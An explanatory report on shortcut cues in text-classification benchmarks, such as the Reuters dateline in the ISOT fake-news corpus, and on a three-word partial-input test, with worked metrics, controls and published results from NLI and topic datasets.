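# Shortcut cues in text-classification benchmarks: when the first few words predict the label

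## Text classifiers, benchmarks and shortcut cues

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate email, or a positive or negative film review. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are shared collections of texts labeled with the correct categories. In some benchmarks, the first few words of a text predict its category only because of how the texts were collected, so a program can score well without processing the rest.

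The ISOT corpus, a widely used collection of real and fake news articles, contains a shortcut cue. According to *FakeSwarm* (2023), a paper on fake-news detection, the corpus's compilers took the real articles from the website of the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Reuters articles usually open with a city and the agency's name, as in "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -". Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's tag in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The corpus has 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles, so a one-line program that answers "real" if it finds the tag and "fake" otherwise would be right about 99.6% of the time without assessing whether any article is true.

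### What a classifier does and how a benchmark scores it

In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a classifier as a function that takes an input x, here a text, and returns one class from a fixed set Y. For a film review, Y might be {positive, negative}. Many classifiers also return a probability for each class, and their answer is the most probable class. Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the correct labels in a training set of texts.

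A program could score well on the training texts by storing them with their labels, so a good score there is little evidence that it can classify new texts. Benchmarks therefore hold some texts back from training. Developers fit the classifier on the training set, compare versions on a separate development set (or validation set), and run the chosen version on the test set, which *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as "hitherto unseen".

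*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses four standard English benchmarks. IMDB contains film reviews and SST-2 contains short phrases from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news items on four topics, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries about 14 kinds of things. IMDB has 25,000 training texts, while DBpedia has 560,000.

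Accuracy is the share of test items that a classifier labels correctly. It means little unless one knows how common each class is. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million others. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. The accuracy of always giving the most common label is called the *majority baseline*. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool for computing it, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which ignores the input. Where all classes are equally common, the baseline is one divided by the number of classes, which is 50% for IMDB, 25% for AG News and about 7% for DBpedia. For ISOT it is about 52%.

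Two other measures look at one class at a time. Precision (P) is the share of the items a classifier put in the class that belong there, and recall (R) is the share of the items belonging there that it found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. A classifier cannot get a high F1 by labelling every email "spam" (full recall, poor precision) or by labelling only the one it is surest of. With several classes, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, in which a rare class counts as much as a common one.

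Jurafsky and Martin give an example with 367 emails in three classes, from which these scores follow:

| Class | Emails | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Normal | 100 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Spam | 251 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The classifier labels 268 of the emails correctly, an accuracy of 73%, while a program that always answers "spam" would reach 68%. The difference is clearer in macro F1, which is 0.61 for the classifier and 0.27 for the constant answer, if F1 counts as zero for a class that a program never predicts.

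### Three kinds of model

The simplest model in this literature is a linear classifier on a *bag of words*, a record of how often each word appears in a text, without the word order. The classifier has a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and uses the total to predict the class.

Naive Bayes is one such method, and Jurafsky and Martin apply it to the sentence "I love this fun film". In their toy model, "love" is a hundred times more likely in a positive text than in a negative one, "fun" is ten times more likely, "I" is half as likely, and "this" and "film" are equally likely in both. The product of these ratios makes the sentence 500 times more likely under the positive class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. Readers can see from the weights which word contributed most, and this transparency is a large part of why researchers use linear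 models to inspect datasets.

A bag of words from a whole article includes the article's opening words but doesn't record their positions. A linear classifier can still give a large weight to an opening word such as "Reuters".

A *transformer* is a neural network that represents each word using the words around it and their order. BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT are transformers that have been *pretrained*, meaning that their developers have already trained them on large amounts of general text. To *fine-tune* one for classification, a developer adds a small linear layer that maps the network's summary of the text to the classes, then trains the whole network on the benchmark's training set. Valdes Gonzalez found that one pass through the training data was usually enough. These networks accept only a limited length of text. Verma set the limit at 256 tokens (words or pieces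 of words) for most runs, while ISOT articles average 415 words. The usual way of shortening texts keeps the opening and removes the end of long articles.

A *large language model* can classify texts without being trained on the benchmark. Valdes Gonzalez did this with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that listed the permitted labels and fixed the form of the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt includes some labelled texts from the training set. Neither changes the model's weights. Fitting a linear classifier or a transformer to a training set also fits it to any accidental regularities in that set. A zero-shot model has not been fitted in this way, unless its pretraining text included the benchmark.

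### Artefacts and shortcut cues

A *dataset artefact* is a regularity introduced by the way people collected, wrote or labelled the data. The ISOT tag came from collection. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) described artefacts that came from writing. The datasets they studied test whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers saw a sentence and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Workers often used a negation in the false sentence. For example, given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. As a result, words such as "no" and "never" can help a program predict the label "contradiction" without the original sentence. Machine-written text can have the same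 problem, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on test items like the training items but fails on items that differ from them systematically. The intended rule works on both. In the paper's example, a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The intended rule uses shape, but a standard network learned to use position, and it dropped to random guessing once position no longer went with the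 label.

A *shortcut cue* is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not what the task is meant to test, so it can fail to predict the label in other data. The term refers to the part a feature can play in a classifier's decision, whereas "artefact" refers to where a regularity came from. A shortcut cue is often an artefact, but it need not be. Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts arise from natural relationships: cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier that detects grass will fail on a cow at the beach even though nobody made a mistake in collecting the photographs. The definition also depends on what a task is meant to test, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is subjective, and researchers disagree about it for some opening words.

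Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sort shortcut cues in text into occurrence, style and concept. An occurrence cue is a particular term or any of a family of terms. Zhou and colleagues built one by inserting the word "honestly" into restaurant reviews, more often in those with higher ratings. Their example of a style cue is a set of beer reviews in which the harsher reviewers are professionals who write formally, so formal language predicts a low rating. A concept cue is a subject that tends to come up with one label, such as a beer's aroma in a task that concerns only how the beer feels in the mouth. The first few words of a text can contain any of these cues. A news agency's tag is an occurrence cue, for example, and three words can be enough to show that the writing is formal.

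*Opening words* here means the first three words of the text as the model receives it, unless another number is given. These words depend on how the articles are formatted. In one public copy of ISOT articles, Hugging Face's *fake news dataset*, the headline comes before the dateline, so the Reuters tag is still in the text but not among the first three words.

### Why a random split does not expose a cue

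Most benchmarks divide their items into training and test sets at random. This catches one kind of bad rule, the kind that relies on peculiarities of individual training texts (*overfitting*). Those peculiarities will mostly be missing from the test texts, so the classifier's score will fall.

A shortcut cue belongs to the whole collection, so a random split puts it in both the training set and the test set. If a random fifth of ISOT becomes the test set, it will have about 4,280 real articles, and about 4,250 of them will carry the Reuters tag. The tag will predict the label there just as well as it does in the training set. A different random split would not change this, nor would collecting ten times as many articles from the same sources.

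Verma formalises the point by writing each article as a pair (s, c), where s is the set of marks its publisher leaves on it and c is the content that bears on its truth. The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much knowing s reduces uncertainty about the label y. It is high in the benchmark, because the two classes come from different publishers, but much lower in the setting where somebody would want to use a fake-news detector. The test score is a sound estimate of how often the classifier would err on more articles from the benchmark's distribution. It estimates the error rate in use only if the articles the classifier is used on have about the same distribution. Training a classifier to minimise errors on the benchmark does not favour using c over using s.

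An *in-distribution test* uses held-out items from the same dataset. A *shifted test* uses data from another source, topic or dataset, where the cue may no longer predict the label. Researchers can also create the shift themselves. Zhou and colleagues set the chance of "honestly" appearing in a restaurant review at 0% for one-star reviews, 25% for two-star reviews, and so on up to 100% for five-star reviews. They then built an "anti-test" set with the percentages reversed. A classifier that ignores the word should do equally well on the ordinary test and the anti-test.

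With naturally shifted data, a lower score is harder to interpret because other things change along with the cue. Changes in class proportions cause the most trouble. A detector that finds 95% of fake articles and wrongly flags 5% of real ones has an F1 of about 0.95 when 46% of the articles are fake, but about 0.82 when only 12% are, even though its error rates on fake and real articles are the same. These are roughly the proportions in Verma's random and topic-shifted test sets, so a fall in F1 on that corpus is not enough by itself to show that a cue has failed.

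### Duplicates, wrong labels and contamination

Three other faults can distort a benchmark score, and people sometimes run them together with shortcuts.

*Duplicates* are texts that appear in both the training set and the test set. Verma found that 19.37% of test articles in a careless split of ISOT also occurred word for word in the training set. A classifier can label these articles correctly by memorizing them. Deleting repeated texts before the split removes the exact copies but leaves a shortcut cue in place, because Reuters reports about different events still open in the same way.

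*Wrong labels* are errors in individual items, such as a hostile review marked "positive". They usually lower the score that even a perfect reader could reach, whereas a shortcut cue raises the score of a program that does not do the task. Gururangan and colleagues write that artefacts "do not render any particular example incorrect". Every sentence with "never" in it may be a genuine contradiction, but too many of the contradictions look alike, so checking each label by hand would not find the problem. The two faults can still share a cause. Where compilers label articles by outlet, as with ISOT, an accurate report from a flagged outlet would count as fake, and the outlet's style becomes tied to the label.

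*Contamination* means that a model's pretraining text included test items. It can affect fine-tuned transformers and prompted language models, but not a linear classifier trained from scratch on only the benchmark's training set. That classifier can still fully exploit a shortcut cue, because the cue is in the benchmark itself and does not depend on a model's pretraining data. Writing or collecting new test items after a model's pretraining has ended removes the contamination, but the new items will still contain the cue if they come from the same sources by the same procedure.

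## The three-word test, step by step

An ordinary test score on a random split cannot reveal a shortcut cue. One way to look for the cue is to hide most of each text from a classifier and measure how much its accuracy drops. Researchers call such a classifier a *partial-input baseline* because it lacks part of the input that the task is supposed to require. The *three-word test*, as this report calls it, applies this method to opening words. It compares the scores of two classifiers on held-out texts, one trained on the first three words of each text and the other on all the words.

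### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give four steps for any test of this kind. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. For opening words, the full procedure is:

1. Remove duplicate texts, comparing them at full length.
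2. Divide the remaining texts into training, development and test sets, and keep this division for every run.
3. Compute the majority baseline on the test set.
4. Cut every text in all three sets to its first k words, starting with k = 1.
5. Train a new classifier on the cut training texts, choosing its settings on the cut development texts.
6. Score the classifier on the cut test texts.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for k = 3, k = 10 and all words, and plot the score against k.

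Duplicate articles have to be removed before the texts are cut to three words. ISOT has 6,251 duplicates by Verma's count, and deleting them is harmless. But removing duplicates after the cut would reduce all the articles that begin "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" to a single item and eliminate most of the cue. If a benchmark comes with an official test set, the simplest approach is to delete from the training set any text that also appears in the test set.

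After the cut, many test texts will be identical to training texts. This is not a leak, because the test is meant to measure how well a repeated opening predicts the label. With three words, a classifier can do little better than look up the opening and predict its most common label. If 40 positive and 30 negative reviews begin "This is a", the best possible accuracy on those reviews is 40 out of 70, or 57%. For a dateline that occurs almost only in real articles, it is close to 100%. The score at k = 3 therefore depends mainly on how unevenly the labels are spread over the openings, though the classifier will also lose some points on openings that are not in the training set.

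Transformers usually cut off the end of a long article, so their full-text score on such an article is also based on its opening, though a much longer one than three words.

### Why the classifier has to be retrained

Retraining the classifier on shortened texts measures how well the opening words alone predict the label. Training one classifier on full texts and shortening only the test texts would take less computation, but it would measure how that classifier performs when most of its input is removed. A low score could then mean that the opening contains little information, that the classifier learned to rely on other words, or that three-word texts are unlike anything in its training set.

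A model's accuracy on reduced text can depend heavily on whether it was also trained on reduced text. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) reduced IMDB film reviews to their stop words, which are very common words such as "and", "of" and "the". BERT reached 68.7% accuracy when they fine-tuned and tested it on the reduced reviews, but 57.7% when they fine-tuned it on full reviews and tested it on reduced ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the second experiment showed less than half of the improvement over guessing that BERT could get from stop words.

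*AIDetx* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, plots accuracy against text length, shortening only the test texts. Its detector learned from all the training data and then classified the first N characters of each test text, with N rising in steps of 50. Accuracy levelled off after about 400 characters on one dataset and about 600 on another. The curve shows how much text that detector needs. It does not measure how much information about the label the openings contain, because a detector retrained on 100-character texts might do better at 100 characters.

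A successful partial-input baseline, such as the retrained classifier, proves that a cue exists but not that full-input models use it, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026). That paper audits AI judges that look for the error in a record of an agent's work. To test whether a judge uses a cue, the paper changes that one cue in a record, leaves the error where it was, and checks whether the judge's answer changes.

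### The retained share

Accuracy at k = 3 is hard to compare across datasets, because their majority baselines differ. The *retained share* allows for this:

R = (A_k − A_0) / (A_all − A_0)

A_k is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the first k words, A_all is the accuracy of one trained on all words, and A_0 is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. R is 0 if the classifier trained on the first k words does no better than A_0, and 1 if it does as well as the one trained on the full text.

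The following numbers are invented. A dataset has four equally common classes, so A_0 is 25%. A classifier trained on the first three words scores 82% and one trained on the full text scores 92%, so R = (82 − 25) / (92 − 25) = 57/67 = 0.85. Two controls use the same split and kind of classifier. One is given three words from random positions in each text, and the other is given the text without its first three words.

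| Input (invented example) | Accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant answer) | 25% | 0 |
| Three words from random positions | 45% | 0.30 |
| First three words | 82% | 0.85 |
| All but the first three words | 90% | 0.97 |
| All words | 92% | 1 |

Three random words keep only 0.30 of the gain in this dataset, so the opening is unusually informative for its length. In some other datasets, any three words would predict the label fairly well, since a sports report, for example, mentions teams and scores throughout. The opening alone is nearly enough for the full score, but it isn't necessary, since the classifier given only the rest of the text loses just two points.

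The two shares, 0.85 and 0.97, add up to far more than 1 because the opening and the rest of the text mostly contain the same information about the label. So R = 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the full-text classifier's gain comes from the opening. The table is consistent with the classifier using the opening, the rest of the text or a mixture of the two.

R works best with accuracy. With F1 for a single class, R depends on the constant answer chosen as the baseline. For example, a linear classifier that Verma trained on ISOT titles alone had an F1 of 0.9265 for the "fake" class, compared with 0.9814 for title and body together. Always answering "real", the more common label after de-duplication, gives an F1 of zero for "fake" articles, and R is then 0.94. If the baseline is instead to always answer "fake", its F1 is about 0.63 and R is 0.84. R also becomes erratic when the full-text classifier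 is hardly better than the baseline, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### Further controls

Training a classifier on the *last* three words tests whether only the opening is unusually informative or whether both ends of a text are. For example, web articles may end with a photo credit and reviews with a verdict. Three words from random positions don't test this, because in a long text they will rarely fall at either end. Random sampling also breaks up phrases, so three consecutive words from a random starting point would be a closer match to the opening.

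The control that removes the opening also shortens the text, and either change could affect the score. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for assigning library-style subject labels to documents, handles a similar problem by comparing two versions of its data. One version deletes every word of a document that names its label, and a "sham" version deletes the same number of random tokens from the same document. Because both versions are equally short, the difference between their scores is due to which words are missing. For the three-word test, the sham would delete three words from elsewhere in each text. This extra control hardly matters for a 400-word article but could matter for a ten-word phrase.

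Text length can also be a cue. Cutting every text to three words removes this cue along with the remaining words, so a length-only baseline helps explain a gap between A_3 and A_all. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) includes such a baseline, which did much worse than every model that used the text.

To check the code, one can shuffle the labels at random and run the procedure again. Nothing in the texts predicts a shuffled label, so a score clearly above chance would point to a mistake, such as a column that contains the answer. Verma did this on ISOT and got an AUC of 0.4974, where chance is 0.5. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fake article a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one.

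Repeated shuffles also give a significance test. The p-value is the share of all runs, including the real one, that score at least as well as the real one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language-model training, notes of its own shuffles that 20 cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. Getting a lower p-value requires more shuffles. A low p-value here shows only that the opening words predict the label somewhat better than chance, which is almost certain in a large dataset.

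Both classifiers should belong to the same model class, because otherwise R mixes the effect of the missing words with the difference between the models. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs described below. It scored 88.28% when trained on both sentences and 70.10% when trained on one alone. With a majority baseline of 34.3%, R is 0.66. A simpler classifier had scored 67.0% on the single sentences, and comparing that score with BERT's full-input score would lower R to 0.61. The error can be much larger when the full-input score comes from somebody else's older model, as in one of the comparisons below.

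### Intervals and paired tests

A test set is a sample, so each accuracy has a margin of error. Suppose the invented dataset has 1,000 test texts, 250 in each class. The 95% confidence interval is then about 80% to 84% for the accuracy of 82%, and about 90% to 94% for the accuracy of 92%.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for R, which combines the two scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the method. One draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, at random and with replacement, and computes the statistic on it. One does this 1,000 times, sorts the results and discards the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. The interval is the range of the remaining 950. For the three-word test, each draw should take both classifiers' answers to the same items, and drawing within each class keeps A_0 fixed.

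The interval's width depends on how often the two classifiers are wrong on the same texts. For example, if both are right on 790 of the 1,000 texts, only the full-text classifier is right on 130, only the three-word classifier is right on 30, and both are wrong on 50, the interval for R is about 0.82 to 0.89.

McNemar's test checks whether two classifiers have the same accuracy, using only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If they were equally accurate, either classifier would be equally likely to be the one that is right on each of these items. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these items do. In Verma's comparison of two linear classifiers on 7,766 test articles, there were only 19 such articles, with one classifier right on 8 and the other on 11. Nineteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly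 65% of the time, so this result is no reason to prefer either classifier. In the invented example, the split is 30 to 130, and p is less than one in a billion.

The test is worth running because overall accuracies don't show how many items the two sets of predictions disagree on. Accuracy was 90% without the opening and 92% with the full text, a difference of 20 items in 1,000. If the predictions disagreed on 40 items, split 10 to 30, p would be 0.002. If they disagreed on 100, split 40 to 60, p would be 0.06. But with a large enough test set, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so R is the better guide to whether the difference matters.

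Neither method accounts for the random seed, which slightly changes a neural network's answers from one training run to the next. In *Context Minimization for Resource-Constrained Text Classification*, Hossain and Kabir (2025) trained BERT on many kinds of shortened text, using five seeds for each. On a BBC news dataset with only 223 test items, the macro F1 of the first-sentence version had a standard deviation of 0.011 across seeds. They used paired t-tests to compare each of 35 shortened versions with the full text. Because so many comparisons would otherwise produce some significant results by chance, they divided the usual 0.05 threshold by 35, to 0.00143. A three-word test with several values of k and several controls needs a similar correction.

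### What counts as the first three words

The test depends on decisions that most papers leave to the software. One invented news article has the headline "Senate passes budget bill" and begins "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - Senators voted". Another has the headline "Wall Street slips at close" and begins "NEW YORK (Reuters) - Shares fell".

| Rule | Washington article | New York article |
|---|---|---|
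| Split at spaces | WASHINGTON / (Reuters) / - | NEW / YORK / (Reuters) |
| Count punctuation marks as words | WASHINGTON / ( / Reuters | NEW / YORK / ( |
| Convert to lower case, keep only letters | washington / reuters / senators | new / york / reuters |
| Put the headline before the body | Senate / passes / budget | Wall / Street / slips |

If punctuation marks count as words, the first three words of the New York article no longer include the agency's name, although it is still in the text. If the headline comes first, the name is missing from the first three words of both articles. In this example, a test at k = 10 would include it again, which is one reason to plot a curve over several values of k instead of relying on one. If k counts a transformer's tokens instead of whole words, the first three tokens may not extend beyond a city name in capitals.

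Converting the text to lower case can merge distinct words. "US" becomes "us", and "WASHINGTON" in a dateline becomes the same word as "Washington" in a headline. If the capitals were the cue, the test will miss it, but a case-sensitive model can still use it.

Some software also drops words by default. The usual word counter in scikit-learn, for example, ignores punctuation and one-letter words. This would have mattered for the government cables in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, where paragraphs started with markers such as (C), (S) or (U) that showed their level of secrecy. The researchers removed the markers because they gave away the answer. A three-word test with the default word counter would never have found them, even though a transformer would have received every one as input.

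Removing stop words harms a three-word text more than a long one. If the software removes them after the cut, a review that opens "This is a" becomes an empty text. If it removes them before the cut, the classifier gets the first three *content* words, which may come from much later in the sentence. The safest rule is to cut the text in the same form that the full-text model receives, keep every word, and report the rule with the result.

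### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the *hypothesis*) follows from another (the *premise*). A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should have very little information for predicting the label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes the single-sentence version of the task as "ill-defined".

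Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, using fastText, a simple program that represents a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. On SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from several genres, it scored 53.9% on test items from the training genres and 52.3% on items from other genres, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other classifiers gave similar results, so the finding didn't depend on fastText.

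Hypothesis length was part of the explanation, along with negation. In SNLI, half of the neutral hypotheses had nine words or more, while 60% of those that followed from the premise had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers often wrote hypotheses that followed from the premise by deleting words from it. The researchers then divided the test set into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time, all given both sentences, scored 92% to 93% on the easy items and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Some of that drop would probably occur without any artefact, because items that one classifier gets wrong tend to be harder for others.

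Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. They took a neural network that normally encodes both sentences and trained it on hypotheses alone. It beat the majority baseline on six:

| Dataset | Origin of the sentence pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% |
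| MultiNLI (development set, same genres) | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Paired by program, judged by people | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Paired by program, judged by people | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | Converted from another task | 57.5% | 61.1% |

The two datasets with hypotheses written by crowd workers had the largest relative gains, but SPR, which researchers generated from templates, also had a large one. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published full-input score of 80.6%. Using that score as A_all would give a retained share of 1.39. The full input contains at least as much information as any of its parts, so a share this far above 1 means that the older full-input model was weak.

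On the other four datasets, the network gave the most common label every time. One of them, DPR, tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Its hypotheses include "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", which a person would reject without seeing any premise. Poliak and colleagues had thought this design would favour a hypothesis-only model, but theirs scored 49.95%, the same as the baseline. A partial-input score shows only what one classifier extracted, and a classifier with more knowledge of the world might extract more.

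*MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) later found the same pattern in a medical dataset, where hypothesis-only fastText scored 62.6% against a baseline of 33.3%. *HypoNLI* (2020) tested a classifier whose only input was whether certain short word patterns occurred in an SNLI hypothesis. It scored 64.4%, compared with 67.2% for fastText with the whole hypothesis. The patterns alone kept about nine-tenths of fastText's gain over the baseline, so most of the information fastText could use was in groups of a few words.

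In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a BERT model trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The cue still worked on the new data in this case, and GPT-4's hypotheses seem to repeat the crowd workers' writing patterns more consistently.

The three-word test borrows this design, but a high score on the opening words is harder to interpret. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of diagnostic methods for this task, describes partial baselines as checks on whether a model needs every part of the input. In natural language inference, the task definition determines which parts should be needed. But no similar rule requires a reader to need more than three words to tell that a news item is about football.

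### The stop-word test

Liusie and colleagues brought the partial-input idea to ordinary text classification, where each item is a single text. They deleted everything except the stop words, shuffled those to remove any trace of word order, and fine-tuned BERT on what was left. They did this for five sentiment or emotion datasets and for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. All six had two equally common classes, so A_0 is 50% and the retained share follows directly from their accuracies:

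| Dataset | Full text | Shuffled stop words | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.6% | 77.3% | 0.57 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.2% | 68.7% | 0.42 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 85.2% | 60.5% | 0.30 |
| SST (film reviews) | 92.4% | 60.3% | 0.24 |
| Twitter (emotions) | 98.4% | 57.8% | 0.16 |
| BoolQ (questions) | 66.9% | 63.1% | 0.78 |

BoolQ has the highest retained share but not the highest stop-word accuracy. BERT with the full text was only 17 points above guessing, so the 13 points from stop words make up most of the gain. A share of 0.78 would mislead readers without the accuracies beside it.

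Liusie and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, close to naive Bayes, that used only stop words. It scored 64.3% on IMDB and 70.4% on Yelp, and it did slightly better than BERT on the Twitter and SST data.

The researchers argue that stop words have no causal connection with the label, so any success must come from a spurious correlation. This claim is too strong for sentiment classification, because the standard list they used includes "not", "no", "very" and "but", and an unhappy reviewer has reason to write "not" more often. The number of stop words also roughly indicates the length of a text. The experiment shows that words with little content can predict labels well above chance, but some of that accuracy may be legitimate.

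### The closest published results for opening words

No published study appears to have compared a classifier trained on three words with one trained on all words. The closest tests use first sentences or other partial inputs, usually to save time. *Text Classification* (2011) describes a program that reads a document one sentence at a time and assigns a label once it has read enough. With plenty of training data, it learned to read only a small part of each document. *Early text classification* (Escalante, Montes and colleagues, 2015) tests naive Bayes on increasing numbers of words. Its intended use is detecting sexual predators, where an early answer is valuable. In *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning* (2017), a network that read 50 words of each scientific document chose the right category more than 80% of the time, compared with 85.67%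 for one that read 500 words.

Hossain and Kabir's experiment is the closest to the three-word design, because they retrained BERT on each kind of shortened text. On AG News, BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.942 with the full text, 0.929 with only the first sentence and 0.890 with only the last. The label in this dataset is therefore easy to predict from either end of the text. However, AG News items average 38 words, so a first sentence can be a large part of one. Three words are a much smaller part, and these scores don't show how far the F1 would fall with so little text.

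## What opening words give away in topic and sentiment datasets

The first three words of a benchmark text may be part of a headline, a news agency's tag, an e-mail address or the start of an opinion, depending on what the compilers collected and how they joined the title, header and body. In several well-known datasets, the most revealing phrase comes a few words after the third, so a test with k = 3 misses it. In one of these datasets, the compilers deliberately removed the phrase.

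AG News, DBpedia and the usual Yelp and Amazon benchmarks all come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). Zhang and his colleagues wanted very large training sets for neural networks that process text letter by letter. They built eight from material that already had categories, web addresses or star ratings attached, so nobody had to label each text individually.

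### AG News

AG News comes from a collection of web articles gathered by the academic search engine ComeToMyHead, according to *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019). Zhang and colleagues kept 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each of the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech). Each item is a headline and a short description, usually joined in that order.

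Some descriptions start with the name of the agency or website that supplied them. In a sample of items on Hugging Face, about one in five has such a tag. One begins "Kerry and Bush Congratulate Red Sox (AP) AP - Count Sen. John Kerry", and others have "Reuters -", "AFP -" or "USATODAY.com -" in the same place.

These tags resemble ISOT's Reuters dateline but are probably a much weaker cue, because the labels here are topics and a general news agency covers all four. In the sample, the "AP" tag appears on the item about Kerry and the baseball team and on three items about company finances. A specialist site's tag should be a better clue. *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* (2024) uses AG News items as worked examples in prompts, and one tagged "SPACE.com -" has the label Sci/Tech. None of these sources measured how well the tags predict the topic.

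As with the invented Reuters articles, putting the headline first keeps the tag out of the first three words:

| Input | First three words of the Kerry item |
|---|---|
| Headline, then description | Kerry / and / Bush |
| Description only | AP / - / Count |

*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) used only the descriptions from AG News, so its texts have the tags at the front. That could make the first three words less informative, because the tag and the dash take up two of them, leaving only one word of the story.

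If the headline came first, a classifier would get openings such as "Wall St. Expected", "Ferrari on Top" and "Kraft Raises Coffee". Many of these name the subject, as is normal in news writing. *Searching News Articles Using an Event Knowledge Graph Leveraged by Wikidata* (2019), which uses over two million AFP news reports, assumes that the title and first paragraph describe the event. It cites the journalist's rule that the first sentence should cover who, what, when, where and why.

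Source marks are a bigger worry when the source determines the label. For Sogou News, a Chinese dataset in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues sorted web domains into categories such as sport and finance, then gave each article the category of its domain. Any phrase that one of those sites puts at the top of its pages would predict the label. The published error rates don't show whether this happened.

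*FrenchNews-7* (2026), a dataset for assigning French articles from several publishers to seven newspaper desks, is a contrasting case. A search of 199 articles for bylines, section headers and publishers' web domains found only four such tokens, and masking them changed none of the class scores. The paper acknowledges that four tokens are not much of a test. The words that contributed most to the model's answers were about the topics, such as "football" and "match" for sport.

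### First sentences in six datasets

The best measurements of how well the start of a text predicts its label come from Hossain and Kabir. Their six datasets are AG News, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups, a set of BBC articles, the Enron collection of spam and legitimate e-mail, and CMLA11, which they built from 26 newspapers, blogs and magazines. They pooled each dataset and randomly split it again into 80% training, 10% development and 10% test data. They shortened the texts to the first, second or last sentence, selected words, or a mixture of these. The table gives BERT's median macro F1 over five runs.

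| Dataset | Average words | Full text | First sentence | First and last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 0.9421 | 0.9285 | 0.9414 |
| BBC | 390 | 0.9888 | 0.9709 | 0.9821 |
| Enron | 307 | 0.9957 | 0.9741 | 0.9867 |
| IMDB | 231 | 0.9358 | not reported | 0.8817 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 182 | 0.7731 | 0.5675 | 0.6362 |
| CMLA11 | 717 | 0.9449 | 0.8594 | 0.9024 |

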